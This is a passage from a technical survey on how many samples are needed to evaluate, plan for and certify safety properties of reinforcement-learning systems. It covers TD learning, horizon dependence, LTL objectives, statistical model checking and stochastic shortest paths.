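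A system can also be easy to evaluate even when its transition model is very hard to learn. In the running example, suppose every state leads to each of the million states with equal probability under the policy. Learning one row accurately enough for the simulation lemma took about 8 × 10⁹ samples. But each state's value is its reward plus the same constant, so values differ by at most 1 and σ is at most 0.5. The discounted sum of σ is then at most 5, and a value error of 0.5 takes on the order of 81 samples per state, before constants and logarithms.

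Pananjady and Wainwright's full bound has another term, proportional to the difference between the highest and lowest values, divided by (1 − γ)N. It matters when a very rare transition has a very large effect. They prove that the plug-in method cannot avoid this term in general, and that a median-of-means estimate can. The median-of-means method splits the samples into groups, averages the next state's value within each group and takes the median of the averages. In their simulations with 10,000 samples per state and 20 groups, it was consistently more accurate than the plug-in method on systems designed to have such transitions.

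Taking the median across groups would be a poor choice for certifying rare failures, though. A failure with probability 1 in 2,000 occurs about five times in 10,000 samples, so most of the 20 groups contain no failure and the median is 0.

### The best that any method can do on one system

A worst-case lower bound shows only that some system needs many samples. A lower bound for a single known system would be meaningless, because a method that always outputs that system's value makes no error on it. Local minimax bounds instead give the smallest error that a method can guarantee on both the given system and the hardest nearby alternative.

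In the one-state example, no method can reliably distinguish p = 0.9 from p = 0.902 with 10,000 samples, because the observed share of stays has a standard deviation of 0.003. The values of these two systems differ by 0.05, so every method must have an error of roughly that size on at least one of them. For p = 0.1 and p = 0.102, the systems' values differ by only 0.002.

Khamaru, Pananjady and colleagues (2020), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning Optimal?*, generalise this argument. With known rewards, no method can have an average error below a constant times γν/√N, where

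ν² = max over s of Σ (discounted visits from s to s′)² σ(s′)².

The sum runs over all states s′ and adds squares because the sampling errors in different states are independent and partly cancel. For the one-state chain, the result matches Pananjady and Wainwright's formula. For the million states with identical rows, a run visits its starting state about once and every other state almost never, so ν is at most 0.5, while the discounted sum is up to 5. The earlier formula therefore gives a sample size about 100 times larger than the lower bound. The lower bound holds only when N exceeds both γ²/(1 − γ)², which is 81 here, and a second threshold that depends on the system.

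### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates values without a transition table. It stores one number per state, and after a sampled transition from s to s′ it moves the estimate for s a fraction of the way towards r + γV(s′). A common refinement, Polyak–Ruppert averaging, uses the average of all estimates so far. Khamaru and colleagues prove that averaged TD learning reaches the smallest possible local error as N goes to infinity, if the step sizes shrink suitably.

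With realistic amounts of data, averaged TD learning can fail to reach the lower bound on error. One experiment tested it on a chain with two states. The first state pays 1 per step and eventually leads to a permanent state that pays 1 − (1 − γ)^λ. A larger λ makes the two states more alike and the problem easier. With γ = 0.99, the permanent state pays 0.9 for λ = 0.5 and 0.999 for λ = 1.5. The experiment ran each setting 1,000 times, with 8/(1 − γ)² or 8/(1 − γ)³ samples per state. As γ approached 1, the error did not follow the lower bound with either constant or gradually shrinking steps, even at the larger sample size, which is 8 million per state at γ = 0.99.

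Their variance-reduced version closes most of this gap. If next states are worth 0 or 10, an ordinary TD step is noisy on that scale, however good the current estimates are. The new method works in rounds, each of which starts by fixing a reference estimate and averaging a large batch of samples to compute its Bellman update accurately. The remaining steps use single samples only to estimate the difference between the current estimate's update and the reference's. If the two estimates differ by at most 0.1 in every state, the noise in this correction is also at most about 0.1. Each round reduces the error left from the previous round to a quarter, apart from new sampling noise, and the batch size doubles from one round to the next.

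The method matches the local lower bound up to logarithmic factors once N is on the order of 1/(1 − γ)³. In simulations on the same chain, its errors shrank at the predicted rates. But the theorem's batch sizes are much too large for practical use. At γ = 0.9, the first batch has more than 250,000 samples per state, not counting the logarithmic factor, while the formula used in the simulations gives 8,000 samples per state in total.

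A tester who can store the samples doesn't need this technique. In Pananjady and Wainwright's simulations on the same kind of chain, the error of the plug-in estimate already grew at the predicted rate. Even ordinary TD learning has an advantage over long simulated runs, because it reuses its estimates for later states. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026) proves that T successive k-step updates have no more variance than one update from runs of kT steps, if both start from the same estimates. The proof assumes the samples are independent of the current estimates, which may not be true of samples from one long run.

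### Actions that are easy to rule out

Finding a good policy also takes less data when the bad actions are clearly bad. The gap Δ(s, a) is the value lost by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Ruling out an action takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, but actions with a gap well below ε need no finer comparison. With a generative model, a 2019 method by Zanette and colleagues therefore needs about

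Σ 1/max(ε², Δ(s, a)²)

samples, summed over all state-action pairs and ignoring the horizon. Suppose that in every state of the running example, nine actions have a gap of 5 and ε is 0.5. The sum per state is then 4.4 instead of 40. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2022), in *Beyond No Regret*, point out a limitation of this result: every state has a best action with a gap of zero, so the total is always at least S/ε². Large gaps can therefore remove the factor A from the worst-case rate SA, but not the factor S.

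They study learners that can only run the system from its start. If every state has a single best action, their measure for finding the optimal policy is

Σ over h of min over π of max over (s, a) of 1/(w(s, a, h) Δ(s, a, h)²),

where w(s, a, h) is the probability that the exploring policy π takes action a in state s at step h. The learner chooses π to make the hardest comparison as cheap as possible. For finding a policy within ε of the best, a version called the gap-visitation complexity requires less precision in states that are hard to reach, since mistakes there cost little. It also counts the actions that are too close to the best to rule out. It never exceeds H³SA/ε². Their algorithm, MOCA, needs about H² times this complexity, plus terms that matter less for small ε.

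Reaching this rate may require deliberately taking bad actions. In one of their examples, the best first action leads to state s₂ with probability p, and a worse one always leads there. A learner that tries to earn reward while it learns mostly takes the better action, so it rarely sees s₂. If p is 0.001 and the gap between actions in s₂ is 0.1, it needs on the order of 100,000 runs to find the best action in s₂, while a learner that always takes the worse first action needs about 100. For a tester with a simulator, reward lost during exploration doesn't matter. But under the better first action, a wrong choice in s₂ lowers the average reward by only 0.0001 per run, so finding the best action there is worthwhile only if ε is smaller than that.

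### Measuring only what changed

Two controllers often act the same way in most states. Suppose an engineer changes how the robot behaves on a ramp that 2% of runs reach, and a long record shows that the old controller falls with probability 0.05. The change doesn't affect runs that never reach the ramp, so the new controller falls with probability at most 0.07. The engineer therefore needs no new runs to show that it meets the owner's limit of 0.08.

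Measuring the difference also takes few runs if a simulator can start on the ramp. Evaluating the controllers separately with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 88,000 runs each to find the difference to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Starting on the ramp reduces this to 36 runs each, because the difference between the fall probabilities from there is multiplied by the 2% chance of reaching the ramp, so an error of 0.5 is small enough. By a similar argument, developers of driverless cars could count miles from an older software version if they can show that an update affects only certain situations and know how often those occur.

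In *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) study when such savings are possible without a long record. In their example, two policies act identically except in two rarely visited states, which runs reach with probability at most 3ε. One policy earns a reward only in the first of these states and the other only in the second. Estimating each policy's value separately takes on the order of 1/ε² runs.

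The complexity of estimating only the differences in the policies' behaviour is at most 15 in this example, for any ε, but no method can succeed with so little data. Which policy is better depends on how often runs reach each of the two states, which depends on the first step, where the policies agree. Learning these probabilities takes at least on the order of 1/ε runs. Narang and colleagues therefore estimate how often runs of one reference policy reach each state, then estimate only how the other policies differ from it.

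In this example, the main terms of the bound are on the order of 1/ε, but a lower-order term is proportional to 1/ε^(5/3), which is larger for small ε. Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.01 the main terms are 100 and the lower-order term is about 2,200, compared with 10,000 for separate estimates. The proven saving is therefore smaller than the main terms suggest.

The difference complexity gives a sufficient sample size, up to logarithms, horizon factors and lower-order terms, in two special cases: problems with a single decision per run, and systems whose actions affect rewards but not transitions. In both, the policy does not affect which states occur, and learning how often they occur takes no more data than learning the rewards.

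### Which unknowns the data can replace

The formulas for easy systems contain the transition probabilities and values that a tester is trying to find. This is not a problem when only one probability is unknown. In the one-state example, the value increases with p, so a Clopper–Pearson interval for p gives a valid interval for the value. The 95% interval for the value is 4.8 to 5.8 after 900 stays in 1,000 samples, and 1.08 to 1.12 after 100 stays. The interval is narrower for the second, easier system, and the tester doesn't need to know in advance that it is easier.

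For larger systems, Pananjady and Wainwright prove a version of their bound that uses the learned table, the observed standard deviations and the learned values in place of the true ones. A tester can calculate everything in this version except the constants, which the theorem does not specify, so the bound does not yet give a usable interval.

In *Instance-Dependent Confidence and Early Stopping for Reinforcement Learning*, Khamaru, Xia and colleagues (2022) use the main sample to estimate the values and the noise in each state, and two separate samples to estimate the discounted visits. They convert these estimates into a margin of error that covers all states at once, and they give explicit constants for the conversion. The tester must still supply the constants in the underlying estimation method's guarantee, and the 2020 theorem for variance-reduced TD learning does not state them.

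The stopping rule, EmpIRE, repeatedly doubles the amount of data, recomputes this margin each time, and stops when the margin is below the target. Each check uses half as much of the permitted failure probability as the previous one. On easy versions of the two-state chain, with a target error of 0.1, EmpIRE used up to about 1,000 times fewer samples than the worst-case formula requires. The true error was consistently far below the computed margin, so the rule still collects more data than necessary.

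Estimated noise is misleading when an important transition does not appear in the samples, as with the Wald interval. If the one-state system stays put in all 1,000 samples, the estimated standard deviation is 0 and the estimated value is 10, but the rule for failure-free runs still allows a true value of about 9.7. A valid margin therefore needs an extra term that shrinks like 1/N.

Bootstrap intervals have no such term. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws artificial data sets from the learned model instead of resampling the logged data. If the logged data contain no failures, the artificial data sets contain none either, so the interval for the failure probability has zero width.

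Other recent work constructs intervals for TD learning. Chen and colleagues note that the constants and logarithms omitted from sample-size results can greatly affect an interval's accuracy. *Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data* (2026) cites a 2026 bound by Wu and colleagues on how far the distribution of TD estimates is from normal. The paper estimates the covariance during learning and assumes independent samples.

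Bonnerjee and Ramdas (2026), in *A general recipe for data-adaptive anytime-valid envelopes for iterative algorithms*, give the first error bounds for TD learning that adapt to the data and hold at every step simultaneously. They track how each update changes the error, then bound the accumulated noise with the kind of sequential methods that keep intervals valid under repeated checks. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) finds the best policy among those that make a single decision, using intervals that adapt to the observed variance and remain valid throughout data collection.

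When temporal-difference learning uses a constant step size, its long-run average can differ from the value it is meant to estimate. *Self-Normalized Inference for Constant-Stepsize Temporal-Difference Learning under Markovian Sampling* (2026) constructs confidence regions from a single run and warns that a region can be valid for this biased average but miss the intended value. For a safety claim, the tester must bound the bias as well as the random error.

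## How the data needed grows with the horizon

Published sample sizes for planning grow with powers of the horizon as high as H⁵ or 1/(1 − γ)⁴. Most of this growth comes from the units used to measure errors and count data, so long tasks are easier to certify than these powers imply. The main difficulties arise when a property has no time limit.

### Runs and transitions

For one fixed policy and a payoff between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 runs for an error of 0.05, whether a run lasts ten steps or a million. A longer horizon makes each run longer, so the tester observes 7,380 transitions with ten-step runs and 738 million with million-step runs. The horizon can also change the expected payoff. For example, a robot that falls with probability 0.0001 per step falls in about 1% of 100-step runs and 63% of 10,000-step runs.

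For planning, stating the error as a share of the range, ε̄ = (1 − γ)ε, removes two of the three powers of the horizon:

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) = SA / ((1 − γ) ε̄²).

The remaining power of the horizon comes from the length of a run. For ε̄ = 0.05, each state-action pair needs 4,000 samples at γ = 0.9 and 400,000 at γ = 0.999. Both amount to 400 runs, because the effective horizon is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

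The table shows the same conversion for other questions, omitting constants and logarithms. In problems with a discount factor γ, H stands for 1/(1 − γ).

| Question | Transitions, error ε in units of value | Transitions, error ε̄ as a share of the range | Runs of H steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy from one state | H³/ε² | H/ε̄² | 1/ε̄² |
| Best policy, fixed transition probabilities | SAH³/ε² | SAH/ε̄² | SA/ε̄² |
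| Best policy, probabilities that change at every step | SAH⁴/ε² | SAH²/ε̄² | SAH/ε̄² |
| Every policy, lower bound | S²AH³/ε² | S²AH/ε̄² | S²A/ε̄² |
| Every policy, by the simulation lemma | S²AH⁴/ε² | S²AH²/ε̄² | S²AH/ε̄² |

With fixed transition probabilities, a run ten times as long has ten times as many steps where errors in the table can affect the result, but it also provides ten times as much data. The two effects cancel because the variance of a run's total payoff is limited, as the variance recursion in the section on planning showed.

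They no longer cancel if the probabilities change over time. If the floor gets wetter during a trip, the learner can't use what happens at step 3 to estimate the probabilities at step 4, so it has to learn H separate tables. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022) note in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that the need for extra data is unavoidable. The reward lost during learning grows by a factor of √H, which corresponds to a factor of H in the number of runs.

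Some older bounds grow with the horizon H even after rescaling. Dann and Brunskill (2015) report in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* that earlier bounds for runs with a fixed number of steps grew at least as fast as H³. Their own bound reduces this to H², a factor that rescaling removes.

### Planning without paying for the horizon

Many of these results assume that no single step gives more than 1/H of the maximum total reward. A failure probability breaks this assumption, because the reward is 1 at the moment of failure and 0 before it. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that without this assumption, the standard bounds for a learner that can only run the system from its start rise from SA/ε² to SAH²/ε² runs, even if the total reward stays between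 0 and 1. In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal had conjectured that some polynomial growth in H was unavoidable.

Wang and colleagues disproved the conjecture with a method whose number of runs grows only as a power of log H. The learner first lists the best policy for every possible system whose probabilities and rewards lie on a fine grid, so at least one policy on the list is nearly best for the real system. The list is enormous, but the number of runs depends only on the logarithm of its length.

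The learner then reuses its data to simulate the candidate policies. For each state-action pair, it stores the observed transitions in a list, in order. To simulate a new policy, it starts in the initial state, takes the next unused transition for the current state and the policy's action, moves to the recorded next state and repeats. As long as no list runs out, this gives the same distribution as a real run. The learner collects real runs of a policy only if its simulated runs would exhaust a list too often. Each time this happens, the new policy visits some state-action pair about twice as often as any earlier policy did. No pair can have more than H visits in a run, so only about SA log H policies need real runs.

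Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the logarithm as well. In a common type of proof, the logarithm comes from counting how many times the number of visits to a pair can double, which is up to log₂(KH) in K runs. If the learner starts with about as many samples of each pair as one run could provide, up to a factor that depends only on S, the number of later doublings doesn't depend on H.

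Collecting those first samples takes the most runs. Li and colleagues run all A^S policies that assign one fixed action to each state. Zhang and colleagues instead split each run in two, using one policy to reach the chosen state and another to revisit it as often as possible. This reduces the number of runs from exponential to polynomial in S.

The table compares the bounds for the small system with 20 states and 5 actions, at an error of 0.05. It omits constants and logarithms, and uses S for the unspecified exponent in the 2021 result.

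| Result | Runs | Growth with H | Runs for 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2020) | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | (log H)³ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Earlier method by Zhang, Ji and Du | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | a power of log H | 80,000 |
| Li and colleagues (2021) | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ | none | 3 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | S⁹A³/ε² | none | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Lower bound | SA/ε² | none | 40,000 |

The horizon-free bounds matter more for theory than for practice. If the earlier method by Zhang, Ji and Du had a factor of (ln H)³, the 2022 bound would be smaller only for horizons above about 10^2,970. The 2020 method also needs extra computing time because it simulates every policy on its list.

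With a generative model, Li and colleagues need S⁶A⁴/ε³ batches of H queries. They count in batches because every method needs at least on the order of H queries to observe an event with probability 1/H per step, and such an event can determine the outcome of a run. Their runs from the start provide enough data to find a plan and to estimate the value of every policy, including policies that change with time.

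### When a run has no last step

"The robot never falls" has no time limit, so a run that is still going after a million steps has not settled the question. Suppose, however, that every step ends an unfinished run, either safely or in failure, with probability at least q. After T steps, a run is still unfinished with probability at most (1 − q)^T, which is at most e^(−qT). This is no more than ε once

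T ≥ ln(1/ε) / q.

For q = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the tester can stop each run after about 4,600 steps. With 738 runs, the total error is at most 0.06, of which 0.05 comes from sampling and 0.01 from stopping early. For the robot's slow policy, q is 0.2 and about 23 steps are enough. If a run cannot end directly from some states, but ends within ℓ steps with probability at least C from every unfinished state, the step limit becomes about ℓ ln(1/ε)/C.

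Without knowing q, the tester can still bound the probability of ever failing. The probability of failing within T steps is never more than this, so simulation can always refute a safety claim. The tester can get an upper bound by counting unfinished runs as failures, provided that safe endings such as the dock are known to be permanent. If 5% of runs have failed and 30% are unfinished, the failure probability is between 5% and 35%, apart from sampling error. These bounds hold for any T, but a poor choice of T makes the interval wide.

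Treating unfinished runs as safe is riskier. One older method stops each run with a small probability at every step and reweights the results. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, tested it on an artificial chain with only 41 states but runs that average about 2.2 million steps. The method gave the wrong answer with a stopping probability of 0.001, and did not finish within 15 minutes with 0.0001 or 0.00001.

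In the same family of chains, the horizon affects how long the runs are but not how many are needed. Simulation with full knowledge of the transition graph took between 115 and 119 runs for chains with 37, 39 and 41 states, while the average run length rose from 141,000 to 537,000 to 2.2 million steps.

### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

Suppose the robot stands in a lift with two unmarked buttons. Each press moves the lift with probability p and otherwise does nothing. In one building, the left button takes the robot to the dock and the right button takes it to the stairwell. In another building, the buttons are swapped. The robot reaches the dock with probability 1 if it presses the correct button until the lift moves, and never reaches it if it presses only the other button.

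Until the lift moves, the learner has no evidence about which building it is in and can do no better than guess. N presses all have no effect with probability (1 − p)^N. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use this kind of example to prove that the learner needs at least

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 presses if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Both buildings have the same few states and actions whatever p is, so no sample size computed from S, A, ε and δ is always enough. A generative model does not help. The learner could keep pressing until the lift moves, but it could not say in advance how long that would take.

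Yang and colleagues extend the argument to linear temporal logic (LTL). They prove that a learner can guarantee a near-optimal policy for a formula, with a sample size polynomial in S, A, 1/ε and 1/δ, if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds. "No fall within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the dock", "never fall" and "visit the charger again and again" do not.

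The proof uses a pattern that gives one verdict if it repeats forever and the opposite verdict if a certain ending follows, however late. For "never fall", the pattern is walking safely and the ending is a fall. Every formula without a fixed deadline has such a pattern, and labelling the states of the two buildings with it reproduces the lift problem. The earlier impossibility result for learned Markov chains concerned using one model to check all LTL formulas. Here a single formula is enough to prove impossibility, because the system is unrestricted.

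Yang and colleagues tested several published learning algorithms while varying p from 0.1 to 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to succeed 90% of the time. Users of these algorithms would not know p.

### Objectives that fade with time

An objective can be learnable without a deadline. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove that a guarantee is possible whenever the objective is uniformly continuous. Uniform continuity means that for every ε there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps get scores within ε of each other. The learner can then ignore everything after step H and use an existing method for finite runs.

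Discounted reward meets the condition because, with rewards of at most 1 per step, everything after step H contributes at most γ^H/(1 − γ). A discounted reward machine, whose reward can depend on past events through a finite automaton, also meets it. Ordinary reachability does not, because two runs can agree for a million steps and then get scores of 0 and 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

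Discounting makes a temporal objective learnable by changing the objective. Suppose a system leaves its normal state with probability 0.001 per step and half of these exits are failures. The probability of ever failing is 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the discounted failure probability is only 0.045, because most failures happen so late that they get almost no weight. Certifying the discounted probability therefore tells a tester little about whether the system eventually fails.

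### What the tester can know in advance

Methods for undiscounted, unlimited properties differ in the knowledge they require.

| Knowledge | How a tester uses it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transition graph | End a run once it can no longer reach the target | Analysing a large graph can take as long as solving the model |
| Mixing time or second eigenvalue, which measure how fast the chain forgets its starting state | Choose a run length or stopping probability | Computing it is as hard as the original problem |
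| Smallest transition probability and number of states | Fix the run length in advance | The length grows exponentially with the number of states |
| Smallest transition probability alone | Decide during each run whether it has settled | Slow if the system settles in a large group of states |
| Recurrence time | Fix the run length in advance | Rarely known |

A lower bound on the smallest nonzero transition probability, p_min, is often the easiest assumption to justify. Daca and colleagues note that chemists usually know limits on reaction rates, and that a program can read p_min from a model's description without building the state space.

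Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi introduced the recurrence time in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023). In a finite chain, every run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and whose states it keeps revisiting. The recurrence time T is the number of steps within which a run visits every state of such a group twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. For a fixed policy, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs of length T give an error of at most 2ε, so the unknown T again affects only the length of each run.

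They also bound T using p_min and S, but the bound is far too large to use:

T ≤ 2S ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^S).

For 12 states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the data needed is about 10¹⁴ steps. This figure allows for a chain in which the only way to visit every state is to take a path of 12 unlikely steps.

### Deciding during the run

Daca and colleagues avoid this worst case by monitoring each run. Suppose a run keeps moving among the same few states. If one of those states had an exit, the run would take it with probability at least p_min on each visit, so the chance of not taking it on k visits in a row is at most (1 − p_min)^k. With p_min = 0.01, about 500 visits to each state give 99% confidence that the run can never leave. If the target is not among these states, the simulation stops and records that the run missed it.

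A run may pass through many groups that look permanent, and each is another chance for a mistake. The method therefore allows the i-th group an error of δ/2^i, which requires

k_i = (i + log₂(1/δ)) / (−log₂(1 − p_min))

visits to each of its states. The errors add up to at most δ for the whole run. They can only turn hits into misses, so the expected share of runs that reach the target is between p − δ and p. A tester who wants an upper bound on a failure probability has to add δ to the result.

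The experiments tested whether a probability exceeds a threshold, with an indifference region extending 0.01 on each side of the threshold, error probabilities of 0.01 and δ = 0.001. The random-termination method used a stopping probability of 0.0001. A dash means the method ran out of time (15 minutes) or memory (5 GB).

| Model | States | Watching each run | Random termination | Simulation with graph analysis | Exact computation |
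|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth | over 569,000 | 5.0 s | 109.2 s | – | – |
| Contract signing | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 31.4 s | – | – | – |
| File transfer | over 40 million | 89.2 s | 15.8 s | – | – |
| Self-stabilising protocol | 10 billion | 570.0 s | – | 505.2 s | 1.4 s |
| Artificial chain | 39 | – | – | 74.8 s | 2.0 s |

The number of states predicts running time poorly. A run of the contract-signing model reaches its single permanent state after about 1,400 steps, while a run of the 39-state chain takes over half a million steps. On a smaller Bluetooth model, simulation with graph analysis took 284 seconds, of which 281 were spent analysing the graph.

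Large final groups are the method's main weakness. In another artificial family, the method took 7.8 seconds when the final groups had 5 states and 431 seconds when they had 500. But it answered a reachability question in 3.4 seconds on a queueing model whose final group has over 501,000 states, because runs usually hit the target before the method had to explore the group. It timed out on an LTL formula for the same model, which does require exploring the group.

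### Unlimited properties under every controller

When a controller chooses the actions, it may be able either to keep the system in a group of states forever or to let it leave. The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues estimates the highest probability of reaching a target, and its upper bounds can get stuck at 1 in such a group. Ordinary updates never lower them because each state's bound can be computed from another state's bound of 1.

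The algorithm therefore looks for groups of states that the controller can stay in forever. It tries every action that seems to stay inside the group, each at least ln(δ′)/ln(1 − p_min) times, where δ′ is the share of δ for one transition. It then lowers the bound of every state in the group to that of the best exit, or to 0 if there is no exit. It keeps its counts from one run to the next.

The bounds also improve with very little data. Suppose an action led to the target once and to a dead end four times. If we allow a 0.1 chance of error, the probability of reaching the dead end is at least 0.32, so the action's value is at most 0.68. The earlier model-free method needed over a billion steps in this example before it could change any bound.

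Ashok and colleagues ran their algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmarks, including some with two opposing controllers. They compared a learner given only p_min with one also given the number of successors of each action. The table shows the width of the final interval for five of the benchmarks.

| Model | States | Number of successors known | Only p_min known |
|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.17 |
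| pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.06 |
| wlan | 2,954 | 0 | 0.87 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 |

When the algorithm was given the number of successors, the interval was narrower than 0.01 on 15 of the 16 benchmarks, and it was narrower than 0.1 within six minutes on 14. When the algorithm was given only p_min, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on just six benchmarks, and on five the algorithm learned nothing. Much of the effort for properties with an unlimited horizon therefore goes into ruling out transitions that do not exist rather than measuring the existing ones.

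Perez and colleagues give a learner that handles all LTL objectives in decision processes. It is given the recurrence time T, defined here as the largest recurrence time of any policy with one fixed action per state. The learner treats every action it has not sampled enough as certain to succeed, which draws it towards those actions. It follows policies that are not near-optimal on at most about S³AT³/ε⁴ steps. This bound is much larger than the SAH/ε̄² transitions for discounted planning, partly because the proof requires every transition probability to be accurate to within ε/(ST) and so does not use the fact that errors can cancel.

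The grid example has 12 states, 4 actions and T = 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, and guarantees only that the policy is within 6ε = 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes and found the best policy every time, so it probably needed far fewer samples.

### Stochastic shortest paths

In a stochastic shortest path problem, every step has a cost, and the controller tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. There is no discount or deadline, but the step costs discourage the controller from wandering forever.

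A simple example shows how much data such problems can take. Suppose each step costs c and reaches the goal with probability q, so the expected total is B = c/q. Raising q by a small fraction x lowers the total by about Bx. Detecting the change takes on the order of 1/(qx²) samples. To notice a difference of ε in the total, x has to be ε/B, and substituting q = c/B gives

B³ / (cε²)

samples. If the better action could be in any state, as in the lower bound for planning, the learner has to sample nearly all pairs this often, or SAB³/(cε²) times in total.

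With a cost of 1 per step, an expected total cost of 100 and an error of 5, this is 40,000 samples per pair. If the minimum cost per step is 0.01 and the expected total is still 100, the number rises to four million, because a run can last 10,000 steps. If the error is a fixed fraction of B, the number of samples again grows linearly with the horizon, which is now B/c.

The bound grows without limit as c approaches 0. Estimating a failure probability is a problem with c = 0, because failing has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. In the lift, pressing a button that does nothing has zero cost, so the costs don't limit how long the learner may have to wait for evidence. If the average time to finish is known to be at most T, that limits the wait, and the example takes up to B²T/ε² samples per pair, or T/ε² for a probability.
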